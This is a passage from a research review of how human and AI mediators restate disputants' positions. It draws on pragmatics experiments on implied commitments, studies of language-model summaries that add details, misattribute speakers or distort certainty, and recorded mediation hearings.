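This evidence has weaknesses. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and in the first study the difference on broken promises only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiments in *Commitment and communication* were also not preregistered, meaning that the predictions and analysis were not formally recorded in advance.

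Hall and Mazzarella also question whether the first study tested implicatures. Ben owes Jack money that Jack needs by Monday, and tells him, "I will definitely pay you back." The deadline is arguably part of what Ben said, because context supplies it just as context completes "You have time".

### Denials and lies

A speaker may be able to take back a hint without contradicting themselves and still not be believed. In an example from Mazzarella and colleagues, Mary fears that her husband is having an affair and asks her friend Susy about it. Susy says she saw him at the cinema with a woman, without mentioning that the woman was his sister, whom Susy knows well. Susy can say without contradiction that she never meant to suggest an affair, but Mary is unlikely to believe her.

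In an online experiment published in 2023, 387 participants read about speakers who broke a commitment they had only suggested. In half the stories, the speaker then denied having made it. The denial reduced blame when the context made the suggestion weak, or when the suggestion was an implicature rather than a detail that listeners fill in, but not when the suggestion was strong. Implying a commitment did not reduce blame by itself, so the advantage of a hint was that it was easier to deny. However, the stories differed in content, which may explain part of the result.

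People may even call a misleading hint a lie. In *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer (2021) asked 185 people to judge 14 deceptive hints. In one, Robert sees Ben, a political rival, kissing Ben's wife in a Paris hotel bar. Back home, where people are gossiping about Ben's marriage, Robert says he saw Ben "kissing a woman".

Participants mostly agreed that Robert had lied, giving an average rating of 5 out of 7. Ten of the 14 hints scored clearly above the midpoint, three were close to it and one fell below. Participants didn't think Robert's words were false, but their ratings for lying rose with how far they thought the speaker had committed himself to the implied claim. The correlation across the 14 stories was 0.87.

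Earlier studies of the same question reached different conclusions. In one, participants rated only four of 15 deceptive implicatures above the midpoint for lying. Wiegmann and colleagues point out that this study didn't explain the speakers' motives, whereas theirs did. The seller can't see the buyer's motives, and a seller who assumes the worst may call the buyer a liar over a hint the buyer meant honestly.

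### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers asked their questions. Choosing between Adam and Joe side by side makes a small difference visible, but people who rate only James could miss it because they have nobody to compare him with. The wording of the question also matters. Participants were more likely to excuse an implied promise when asked whether it was broken than when asked whether they would rely on the speaker again.

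Promises also differ from reports of fact. Joe could have been mistaken about the projector, but James controlled whether he brought food. The buyer likewise decides whether the review comes down, so the promise studies are the better guide to the jersey dispute.

Another difference is how strongly the words convey the hint. Wiegmann and colleagues discuss Dennis, who is asked if he is going to a party and answers, "I have to work." This answers the question only if he means no. They contrast him with a doctor who knows that a dying woman's son has just been killed and tells her, "I saw your son yesterday and he was fine." The doctor's reply would make sense even if it implied nothing about today.

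The buyer's hint that the review is negotiable is like Dennis's answer, while the idea that a refund alone would be enough is more like the conclusion the woman draws from the doctor's reply.

The same words can commit a speaker to more when the listener relies on them. In an example from Bonalumi and colleagues, someone says "It's 7.30" to a person who has to catch a train at 7:32. The speaker is committed to the exact minute if both know about the train, but only to an approximate time otherwise. Similarly, if the seller writes, "I'm refunding you now so that you'll take the review down," and the buyer accepts the money without comment, the buyer can hardly say later that the review was never part of the deal.

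None of these experiments varied all of these factors together, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

### When somebody else reports the hint

These results support telling the seller that the buyer hinted at an offer, because listeners hold people to implied promises, especially ones the listeners rely on. They also support reporting the hint as a hint, not as a statement, because people sometimes judge a speaker less harshly for hinting at something than for stating it, and they more readily accept a denial when the hint was weak.

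Morency, Oswald and de Saussure, in *Explicitness, implicitness and commitment attribution*, explain how a reporter's choice of verb could remove this protection. If someone reports that "Laszlo said he would come", listeners assume that Laszlo was explicit about it, even if they don't know his exact words, and hold him firmly to it. If the reporter says that Laszlo "implied" he would come, listeners know they are getting the reporter's interpretation, and how far they hold Laszlo to it depends on how much they trust the reporter.

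On this theory, a mediator who tells the seller "The buyer said they would remove the review if compensated" makes the buyer seem more committed than the original message did. The seller may send the money because of this, and then feel the buyer owes them even more. In Bonalumi and colleagues' stories, the speaker knew that the hearer was relying on the promise and could have corrected any misunderstanding, but here the buyer may not know what the mediator told the seller.

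A denial is also harder to believe after a mediator has relayed someone's position. The buyer may truthfully protest, "I never said that," but the seller has to choose between the buyer's word and that of a neutral mediator.

A mediator can make this mistake honestly. In the experiments in *The Verbatim Access Effect*, a recorded guide interrupted a word-recognition task to tell participants, "I'm not suggesting that you're responding too slowly." She added that it was important to give the first answer that came to mind. A few minutes later, participants in the first experiment were asked whether she had said they were responding too slowly. Of those who had no transcript of her words, 65% agreed that she had, compared with 50% of those who could reread them.

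In a later experiment, about a third of participants forgot that the guide had disclaimed the criticism, and most of them remembered only the criticism. A human mediator working from memory could turn a hint into a statement in the same way. An AI assistant with the messages in front of it can check the wording. Showing the seller the original words should help too, although half of the participants who could reread the guide's words still took the hint as something the guide had said.

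### An experiment with a relay

Participants in all of these experiments read or heard the speaker's own words rather than a third party's summary. The claim that relaying a statement makes the speaker seem more committed is therefore an inference from theory and from studies of direct communication.

An experiment could test it by asking people to imagine being the seller and giving each of them one version of the buyer's message.

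| Version | What the participant reads |
|---|---|
| Original hint | "I can't remove my review without compensation." |
| Explicit promise | "I'll remove my review if you compensate me." |
| Hint relayed as a statement | "The buyer said they would remove the review if compensated." |
| Hint relayed as an interpretation | "The buyer seems open to removing the review if compensated." |
| Relayed statement with the original attached | The relayed statement, followed by the buyer's own sentence |

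Every participant would then learn that the seller offered a refund and the buyer accepted it but left the review up. In half the stories the seller would already have paid, and in the other half the seller would find out in time to cancel the payment. The researchers would ask whether the buyer had broken a promise, whether the buyer owed an apology, whether the participant would deal with the buyer again, and how much the mediator was to blame.

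If participants judged the buyer more harshly after the relayed statement than after the original hint, the relay would have made the buyer seem more committed. Comparing the results with those for the explicit promise would show how large that effect was. The other two versions would show whether cautious wording or an attached quotation prevents it.

Participants who read a relay would then see the buyer's original message and a denial that the buyer had promised anything, and would answer again. If they still blamed the buyer, correcting a bad relay afterward would not be enough.

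The researchers should ask participants what they thought the buyer meant, but keep everyone in the main analysis. A relay may work partly by making more people notice the hint, and excluding those who missed it would hide that effect. The experiment should also include several disputes, because results in the promise studies varied so much from one story to another.

Suppose 50% of participants would say the buyer broke a promise after reading the original hint, and 65% after reading the relayed statement. The researchers would need about 170 people per version, or 850 for all five versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing whether the effect depends on reliance would take more people. A follow-up could vary whether the summary came from a neutral mediator, the buyer's assistant or the seller's assistant, since the seller has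 different reasons to trust each.

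## What language models add when they restate people

In the experiment just described, a relay turns the buyer's hint into a statement. Language models often make this kind of change when they summarize or reword text. They also add details that nobody gave, confuse who said what, and make unusual opinions sound more ordinary. Most of the evidence comes from research papers, medical notes, essays and everyday chats. It shows which mistakes to look for in a relay, but not how often each would occur in a dispute.

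### Details that nobody stated

Greg tells Betsy that he has to stay late at work, and she asks about Johnny. Greg wants her to pick Johnny up, but she is working late too, and Tuesdays are Greg's days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary of the chat called Johnny "their son".

The guess that Johnny is Greg and Betsy's son is sensible, but neither of them said so. He could be Betsy's son from an earlier relationship, or a nephew who lives with them. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, call this a circumstantial inference, a detail that the conversation makes plausible but nobody stated. They connect it to Grice's maxim of quantity. Greg and Betsy presumably both know whose child Johnny is, so they have no reason to mention it. The model adds an answer for a reader who doesn't know.

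A circumstantial inference has less support than an implicature, because Greg wasn't trying to tell anyone that Johnny was his son. Unlike a factual mistake, though, it may well be true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates factuality, whether a statement is correct, from faithfulness, whether it sticks to the source. A mediator's assistant needs to be faithful even if its guesses are usually correct.

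To find out how common such additions were, two linguists checked summaries of everyday conversations by GPT-4 and by Alpaca-13B, a smaller open model. They marked anything the conversation contradicted or didn't support. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one such passage. A linguist on the research team then sorted the errors by type. Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the combined errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca, compared with 1% of those by BART, an older model trained specifically to summarize.

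BART made errors in more of its summaries than GPT-4 did, but over half of those errors were logical, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced "not". Someone who knows the dispute can often spot a mistake like that. "Their son" is harder to question because it reads like something Greg or Betsy mentioned, and the automatic checkers of the time struggled with it too. Both language models date from 2023, so these figures can't show how often current models do the same.

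The harm from adding an unstated inference depends on the setting. Ferracane and colleagues point out that inferring diabetes from a patient's talk about blood sugar is more serious than inferring a family relationship. But in a custody case, whether a child is "their son" could be the point in dispute.

Models sometimes add evidence as well. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, closely compares some texts with the versions Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, wrote to improve them. It reports that where an author had cited references, the model invented more. This manual comparison covered only ten texts from each dataset, so it doesn't establish a rate. But a single invented source could hurt someone in a dispute, because the other side would blame them for it.

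A model can also add meaning by choosing one sense of a vague word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) classifies the risks of letting models settle what ambiguous and value-laden terms mean. A model that reports the buyer's "compensation" as a "refund" makes such a choice without telling the seller that the buyer left the form of compensation open.

The opposite mistake is to miss what a person implied. In another conversation from the 2024 study, Alyssa says of the singer Fergie's performance of the national anthem, "The best part is that she acts like she nailed it." A model reported that Alyssa liked the performance, although her remark implied that she didn't.

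Evidence on how well models follow what speakers imply is patchier. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models break Grice's maxim of quantity, by giving too much or too little information, more often than his other maxims. It also cites a 2025 finding that smaller models understand language in context less well than children do. Neither finding settles whether a current model would recognize the buyer's hint. But the first fits the mistakes that matter in a relay, such as dropping the buyer's request for an apology (too little information) or adding "their son" (too much).

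### Words attributed to the wrong person

A model can report a remark accurately but attribute it to the wrong speaker. In one of the conversations that Ferracane and colleagues examined, the second speaker said, "Please call me or send e-mail." The model wrote that the first speaker had invited the second to call or email.

A summary that credits a statement to the wrong speaker contains a misattribution, which is one kind of referential error. Misattributions made up 58% of the referential errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca, both released in 2023, and the rest were mix-ups over what a pronoun or noun referred to. For BART, misattributions made up only 5%. These percentages are shares of referential errors, so they don't show what proportion of summaries named the wrong speaker.

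In the jersey dispute, the mediator was the first to suggest a refund in exchange for the jersey. If a model attributed that suggestion to the buyer, the seller would think the buyer had offered to give the jersey back. The seller might not notice the error, because people in a negotiation keep discussing the same few terms and either side could plausibly have proposed any of them.

### Claims that become more certain or less certain

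A radiologist noted extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, as one possible explanation. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the report and attributed the space to the disease. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call this certainty distortion, meaning that a paraphrase keeps a claim's subject matter but makes the writer appear more or less sure of it.

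The change can hurt the person a mediator is representing, because listeners punish confident mistakes more than hesitant ones.

Belem and colleagues asked models to reword single sentences from research papers and radiology reports. A separate model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the reworded sentence expressed more certainty, without knowing which was which. The researchers checked this method against the judgments of 129 people. The people often disagreed with one another, but GPT-5.4 mini matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did.

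The main experiment used five models, including GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. When they paraphrased a scientific finding, they changed its certainty in 38% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. For radiology sentences, the range was 24% to 38%. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, usually 1.5 to 2 times as often.

Larger models had the same problem. The table shows how often three of them changed the certainty of a sentence in each direction.

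| Model | Science rewritten as news: more certain | Science rewritten as news: less certain | Radiology paraphrased: more certain | Radiology paraphrased: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

GPT-5.4 softened scientific claims twice as often as it hardened them, so models don't all err in the same direction. Softening also misrepresents people. If a tenant writes that the ceiling leaks and the mediator reports that "the tenant believes the ceiling may be leaking," the landlord has less reason to hurry.

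The request for a news story explains some of the change, because journalists also make findings sound firmer. But when the researchers applied the same test to human-written news reports about these findings, certainty had changed in only 24% of cases. This wasn't a controlled comparison, since the journalists may have known more about the research than they could learn from one sentence.

Belem and colleagues suggest that models do better on radiology because those sentences describe one patient, about whom a model has no prior information. A scientific finding may resemble something the model read in training, and the model may use the more familiar wording instead. If that is right, a dispute over one jersey should be closer to radiology than to science. Models might do worse on complaints about landlords or late deliveries, since they have read so many of them.

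Language models show a similar bias when they restate longer medical documents. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 findings, each with the phrase showing how certain the writer was. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b summarized each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for a patient.

Without special instructions, the models kept 33% to 55% of the findings. Among those, they preserved the original level of certainty in 34% to 46% and turned 38% to 45% into definite statements. They added caution in only about 2%. Automatic rules extracted the findings, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. More than a third of the findings were confident denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so the results don't measure lost hedges alone.

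A model can also make a claim broader without making it sound more certain. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the research they summarized. They looked for three changes:

- A result about a specific number or group becomes a general truth, such as "parental warmth is protective".
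- A result in the past tense moves into the present.
- A description becomes a recommendation. "OCD patients benefit from CBT", for instance, turns into advice that doctors should recommend this therapy.

In a dispute, a language model could restate "The seller ignored two of my messages" as "The seller ignores customers", or turn a complaint about a late delivery into a demand for compensation.

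In tests from March 2025, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Conclusions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't differ significantly in breadth from those in the original abstracts. Another comparison covered only GPT models and DeepSeek. Their odds of stating a broad conclusion were nearly five times those of experts who had summarized the same medical articles for a journal.

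### Asking the model to be careful

To preserve uncertainty, Du and colleagues told their models to rely only on the source and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. These instructions helped every model on both tasks. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries for clinicians, the share of findings with the right level of certainty rose from 46% to 63%, but in its versions for patients it rose only from 39% to 46%.

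Belem and colleagues added three instructions one after another: keep the meaning, don't add unsupported content, and don't change the certainty. Together these reduced the share of altered paraphrases from 51% to 40%, averaged across the five smaller models. The first two instructions didn't remove the bias toward greater certainty. With the third, models still made errors, but they overstated and understated certainty about equally often. This balance would help a mediator little, because overstating one person's claim doesn't make up for understating another's.

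Peters and Chin-Yee got the opposite result. Telling models to "stay faithful to the source material" and avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the chance of broad conclusions, according to Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns*. Their study used older models and a prompt that didn't mention how far a result applied, and either difference could explain the conflict.

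Even a model that follows such instructions can shift the emphasis. *Semantic degradation of scientific text in AI editing* qualitatively compares a scientific text with versions edited by a language model that was explicitly told to preserve the meaning. The model introduced no factual errors, but it changed how strongly different points came across. People can make a similar mistake, as Nora did when she gave too much weight to Rena's remark about presenting the topic.

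### Restating a restatement

A position may pass through several models before it reaches the other side. The buyer's assistant drafts a message, the mediator's assistant summarizes it, and the seller's assistant condenses the summary. Each step can cause paraphrase drift, a change in meaning that comes from restating a text. For example, the mediator's assistant might write that the buyer "seems open to" removing the review, and the seller's assistant might shorten this to "will remove".

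In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models rephrase 30 BBC news articles of 100 to 200 words in chains of 100 steps, with each version becoming the input for the next. They prompted the models to preserve the full meaning. Some chains used a single model, some combined Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and others added Gemma 2 9B to those two.

The researchers used five standard measures to compare each version's wording and meaning with the original. To measure factual accuracy, they split each version into single claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check whether the original article supported them. Similarity in wording and meaning fell quickly, while accuracy fell more steadily and showed no clear sign of leveling off by the hundredth version. Llama on its own lost the least and the mixture of all three models lost the most, which suggests that more may be lost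 in disputes where each side uses a different assistant.

But a person's position is unlikely to go through 100 rounds, and these were small models that are now well out of date. Belem and colleagues tested newer models on chains of five paraphrases. Most of the change in certainty came in the first round for scientific findings, but it kept growing for radiology sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This may be because they contained about three times as many hedging words as the scientific findings, so the model had more to remove.

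Mohamed and colleagues looked for ways to slow the loss, but only in translation, the main subject of their study. In these chains, a model repeatedly translated an English text into another language and back. One chain, between English and Thai, began with a news story about a lorry driver whose load of slabs wrecked a passing car. By the tenth round, the story was about a bus that was fined because of a large rock, and by the hundredth, it was about a small car that received compensation after an explosion.

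A stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any details, helped. So did lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At the lowest temperature, Llama's accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds between English and French and then held steady. Accuracy fell several times faster through Thai than through French.

Lowering the temperature reduced overgeneralization in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, but it doesn't always help. When Belem and colleagues removed the randomness altogether, their models changed the certainty of more sentences, mostly by increasing it.

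The most reliable way to avoid accumulated drift is for every assistant to work from the original messages rather than another assistant's summary. The first restatement can still be wrong, but later ones won't build on its mistakes.

### Individual views that become typical ones

Some parties to a dispute are groups, such as the tenants of a building. When a model summarizes what a group wants, it may leave out members who disagree with the rest. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* examined this with two questions, about tariff policy and how AI changes people's lives. For each question, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the US and asked participants whether they held a minority view. Models then summarized all 1,000 opinions.

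*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that every model in the study represented minority opinions less well than the others. According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), the same research also found that the order in which a model received the opinions could change its summary. A summary could therefore omit a tenant's wish to stay and fix the building because most neighbors want to leave, or perhaps because of where the tenant's message came in the order.

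Rewriting can also pull one person's view toward a common one. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to fixing only the grammar.

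One student concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku was supposed to correct only the grammar, but it wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The edit reversed the student's comparison, removed "perhaps" and implied that the student would accept the cars under a certain condition, which would be a concession in a negotiation.

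To compare all the essays, Abdulhai and colleagues used software that converts each text into numbers so that similar texts end up close together. The students' own revisions moved the essays slightly, in various directions. All three models moved them further and in much the same direction, which the researchers interpret as toward support for self-driving cars. This measure also reflects style and word choice, so a large change doesn't prove that a model altered someone's opinion. The edited conclusions are more direct evidence, but the researchers illustrate these with selected examples.

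The models also removed personal detail. Even when told to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) similarly found that when models rewrote personal stories, they used less first-person language and replaced accounts of particular events with more abstract reflection. A mediator's assistant that did this might turn "I waited three weeks and nobody called me" into "Communication was poor", which the other side could agree with without accepting any blame.

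A language model may change how a person's position comes across before a mediator is involved. In one experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let some of them use GPT-4o mini. Neutral essays were 69% more common among those who relied on it heavily than among those who had no access to a model. People chose how much to use the model, so those without strong opinions may have relied on it more. But if the model did make people sound more neutral than they were, a mediator that faithfully relayed their writing would be passing on positions they don't hold.

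A model may also replace someone's view with the one it expects from people like them. For example, a landlord might write that they would rather keep a good tenant than raise the rent, and the model might report that the landlord wants more rent. The studies of deliberation and essays don't test for this. To do so, researchers would need to attribute the same message to people from different groups and see whether the model's restatements differ.

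People also make such assumptions, as the Heritage Foundation's critics did. The foundation's defenders could answer them, but the landlord could not reply without seeing the summary.

### Why models make these changes

Researchers have tested some explanations for changes in certainty. The other types of change have less evidence behind them.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
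| Shortening the text removes hedges | Belem and colleagues compared texts of similar length and still found a bias | Tested; not a full explanation |
| Random word choice | Removing the randomness increased the changes in certainty | Tested; not the cause |
| The model believes or disbelieves the claim | Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's beliefs and its changes | Tested; not supported |
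| The model doesn't recognize hedges | Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 78% correctly when Du and colleagues asked it to | Tested; at most part of the explanation |
| Models copy the habits of a type of writing | Science news favors confident language | Conjecture |
| Training rewards confident answers | Earlier research on question answering, but not on rewriting | Conjecture |
| Training examples contain summaries with added details | No direct test in these studies | Conjecture |
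| Models expect certain people to hold certain views | No direct test in these studies | Conjecture |

The fourth explanation is the least settled. Gemini classified "possible" and "probable" less accurately than plain denials, and *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' ability to express certainty and doubt is limited and unreliable. Even so, Gemini recognized hedges far more often than it preserved them. Du and colleagues conclude that models may favor short, fluent text over preserving the exact degree of doubt.

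Training could explain those priorities. Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study of question answering in which human raters penalized uncertainty and models trained on their ratings came to favor confident wording. Peters and Chin-Yee also suspect that training models to be helpful makes them less likely to express doubt. Neither group tested this on summaries or paraphrases.

One possible cause of added details is what Cossio lists as "source-reference divergence", where the reference answers in training examples contain information that the source text lacks. If people wrote reference summaries using knowledge from outside the text, a model trained on them could learn to add plausible details.

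A model's expectations about people may come from the same process. It learns which things usually go together, so it may predict that a couple who share the kindergarten run have a son, or that a landlord who writes about rent wants to raise it. The test of models' beliefs doesn't rule this out, because it measured whether models judged a scientific claim to be true, not what they predicted a particular kind of person would say.

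## What a mediator's inferences do to a dispute

Human mediators also add to what people say, often on purpose. Defenders of the third view think these additions help people settle, while defenders of the first think they take control of the dispute away from the parties. Recordings of real mediations show how a mediator's additions can make a party trust the mediator less. There is less evidence than one might expect that such additions lead to more settlements.

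### From rephrasing to replacing

Garcia (1995), in *The Problematics of Representation in Community Mediation Hearings*, analyzed transcripts of videotaped hearings and found that mediators differ in how far they intervene when they represent someone. Some only rephrase, restate or elaborate a person's position. Others go beyond what the person said and argue in their place in the negotiation, which Garcia calls "replacing" the disputant.

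In the jersey dispute, the scale might look like this:

| What the mediator does | What the seller hears |
|---|---|
| Rephrases | "The buyer won't take the review down for nothing." |
| Elaborates | "The buyer won't take the review down for nothing, because they paid for a jersey they didn't want." |
| Replaces | "Why should the buyer take the review down when your listing misled them?" |

In the last row, the seller is arguing with the mediator. The buyer may not have wanted to make the mediator's argument, and the seller now has reason to doubt that the mediator is neutral.

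Garcia found that people in mediation never represent themselves entirely freely, because the format and the mediator's actions limit how they can put things. Garcia's later chapter, *Mediator Representation of Disputants’ Positions* (2019), describes a mediator who influences the discussion by controlling when the topic changes, while officially remaining neutral. So a mediator who adds nothing to anyone's words can still steer a dispute.

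### Sheila and Doreen

*Disputing Neutrality* (Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, 2002) examines a small-claims hearing in which one party accused the mediator of bias. The hearing was one of 30 sessions videotaped for a study of how people reach agreement. The mediator had worked for several years at a city-run center in the American Midwest, and nobody had accused her of bias before.

Sheila said she had lent a coworker, Doreen, $250 and a CD player and had got neither back. She had brought a tape of a phone call in which, she said, Doreen's boyfriend Andrew admitted they still had the player. Doreen denied borrowing the money or having the player, and thought Sheila was making these claims to stay in contact with her.

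Sheila spoke first. The mediator summarized her story as a loan of $250 and asked, "With the understanding that Andrew would pay you fifty dollars a week?" Sheila replied, "That's what she was telling me," and the mediator accepted the correction. It was small but useful, because an "understanding" implies that both women had agreed, whereas Sheila was only reporting what Doreen had told her. Doreen had not yet spoken, and she later denied that there had been any loan.

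The mediator then asked Sheila if she had a receipt for the CD player. Garcia and colleagues think this may have sounded as if the mediator already believed Sheila and only wanted to know what the player was worth.

She treated Doreen differently:

| Moment in the hearing | To Sheila | To Doreen |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting her story | "What's been going on?" | Asked her to "respond" and to say what happened "as she sees it" |
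| Restating it | "Let me see if I understand what you're telling me so far." | "So you're saying there was no two hundred and fifty dollars?" |
| Hearing about her troubles | "It must really frustrate you." | "Is there anything new that you want to tell me right now?" |

The mediator's "So you're saying" was accurate, since Doreen had denied the loan, but Garcia and colleagues hear doubt in the phrase and in the mediator's tone. They compare it to "caller claims," which emergency call takers wrote in their reports when they were skeptical of a call. A text-based AI mediator has no tone of voice, but it could create the same impression by writing that Sheila "explained" something and Doreen "claims" something.

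At one point the mediator asked Doreen whether she thought Sheila was doing all this "simply to get reinvolved in your life". Doreen answered, "Yes! Exactly!", the emphatic confirmation that teachers of looping tell mediators to wait for. The mediator immediately asked, "How would that happen?", again in a skeptical tone, so Doreen still had to defend herself against the person whose restatement she had just confirmed.

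The mediator also challenged Doreen with Sheila's evidence: "Sheila says she has something on a tape!" Garcia and colleagues give exchanges like this as examples of replacing. The mediator didn't invent the tape, which Sheila had mentioned herself, but she was arguing Sheila's case for her.

Near the end of her turn, Doreen said she wasn't angry with Sheila and just wanted "a separation." This was an interest, which mediators often have to work hard to uncover. The mediator said, "let's see what we can accomplish here," and asked Sheila to respond.

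When the mediator later told Sheila she could play the tape, Doreen objected and accused the mediator of bias. She asked why the mediator had talked about how stressful this must be for Sheila but had not said the same about her. The mediator denied taking sides and became argumentative, saying she had given Doreen ample time to talk. Doreen replied that Sheila had been given two turns. The mediator ended the hearing because of the accusation.

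### What one hearing can show

Doreen complained about sympathy and speaking time but didn't mention "So you're saying". The way the mediator restated her position may or may not have added to her frustration.

Garcia and colleagues think the main cause was the mediator's attempt to help Sheila, who had seemed less able to take part. Sheila fidgeted, avoided eye contact and spoke in a monotone. The mediator didn't explain why she was giving Sheila extra help, so Doreen took it as favoritism. There are other possible causes. The mediator hadn't told the women at the start that they could each speak more than once. She had rebuked Doreen for interrupting, although Doreen was answering the mediator's question. Sheila had also told her story first, and earlier research suggests that the first speaker gets to define what the dispute is about.

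One hearing can show how a mediator can lose a party's trust by using ordinary techniques unequally, but not how often this happens or which of these causes mattered most. The researchers chose this hearing because of the complaint, and they don't report whether mediators used the same phrases in the other 29 hearings without trouble.

When Doreen complained, she cited remarks like the mediator's comment to Sheila that some of what Sheila had heard "must have been difficult". Sheila may well have found it difficult and been glad that someone noticed. An inference can be correct and welcome to the person it describes, yet make the other party trust the mediator less.

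### Restatements that propose common ground

*Formulating solutions in mediation* (Stokoe and Sikveland, 2016) examines 30 recorded sessions about disputes between neighbors. When mediators restated a complaint, they often proposed common ground between the two sides. They also reconstructed people's versions of events and used restatements to lead into decisions about what should change. This let them guide people toward an agreement without giving direct advice.

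Suppose one neighbor says, "He drums until midnight," and the other says, "She bangs on the wall whenever I touch the kit." A mediator might reply, "So you'd both like to be able to relax at home." Neither neighbor said that, though it is probably true and gives them something to agree on. It also leaves out the drumming until midnight. They may still accept it because, as Heritage and Watson showed, a restatement invites agreement.

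Stokoe and Sikveland analyzed what restatements do in a conversation. They didn't compare sessions where mediators proposed common ground with sessions where mediators didn't, so their study can't show whether the technique leads to more settlements.

### Outcomes in custody cases

A Maryland study of custody mediation, the Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in Child Access Mediation* (2016), followed what happened afterward. Observers recorded 35 kinds of mediator and participant behavior, and researchers surveyed parents before the mediation, right after it and six months later. The sample was 135 cases and 270 participants, according to the Maryland Judiciary's summary of the results, *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*. The researchers grouped strategies that mediators tended to use together.

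| Strategy | What it included | What happened when mediators used more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting | Restating feelings, naming interests, clarifying topics | Parents were more likely to say the other had listened, but less likely to reach an agreement |
| Eliciting | Asking parents for solutions and summarizing them | Parents were more likely to say the other had listened, and more likely to reach an agreement |
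| Telling | Giving opinions, offering solutions | No significant effect |
| Directing | Explaining one parent to the other, supporting one parent's ideas, enforcing rules | Parents were less likely to say the mediator respected them, and filed more adversarial court motions within a year |

These results only partly support the third view. Naming an interest often goes beyond a person's words. When mediators did more reflecting, including naming interests, parents got on better but settled less often. Parents reached agreement more often when mediators asked them for their own solutions.

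The effect may also depend on whom the mediator is talking to. When a mediator names a parent's interest to that parent, the parent can correct it. In the last row, the mediator was "explaining" one parent to the other. This category covered both reinterpreting a parent's behavior and simply stating that parent's position, so even an accurate statement counted as directing.

But the study can't show that relaying positions caused harm. Explaining made up only about 1% of what mediators did, and the analysis combined it with enforcing rules and taking sides. The researchers also didn't assign strategies at random, so mediators may have been more directive with parents who were already more hostile. The analysis did adjust for the parents' prior attitudes and for whether anyone had called the police.

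The findings on private sessions are relevant to AI mediators that message each side separately. When mediators spent a larger share of the time in private sessions, parents were more likely to say that the mediator respected them and didn't take sides. But they also became more hopeless about the situation and less confident that they could work with the other parent. Private sessions had no significant effect on whether the parents reached an agreement.

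Other research also finds that a technique can affect settlement and relationships differently. Slides from the Supreme Court of Ohio (2018) reviewing studies of mediation list several such techniques, including suggesting options, giving opinions and pressing the parties. A settlement rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how a mediator's inferences affect the people involved.

### AI mediators in the jersey dispute

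Hale and Gratch compared AI mediators with human ones in the jersey dispute. They recruited 164 people to play the seller against GPT-4o and gave 55 an AI mediator, 50 a human mediator and 59 no mediator. The 50 human mediators were crowd workers without professional training. In the AI condition, GPT-5 mini rated the need to intervene from one to ten after each message, and when the score was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote the intervention.

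Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell after an AI mediator intervened, from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from zero to one, a drop of about 0.3 standard deviations. It didn't fall significantly with a human mediator or with no mediator. Positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after AI messages, but the three conditions didn't clearly differ in this. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotions, and its scores matched people's ratings moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear and sadness, which also counted as negative.

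Hale and Gratch also tested whether mediators helped the two sides find trades that benefited both. They measured the room for such trades, called integrative potential, by comparing how the buyer and seller had divided their 100 points among the four issues:

*IP* = 1 − (*b* · *s*) / (|*b*| |*s*|)

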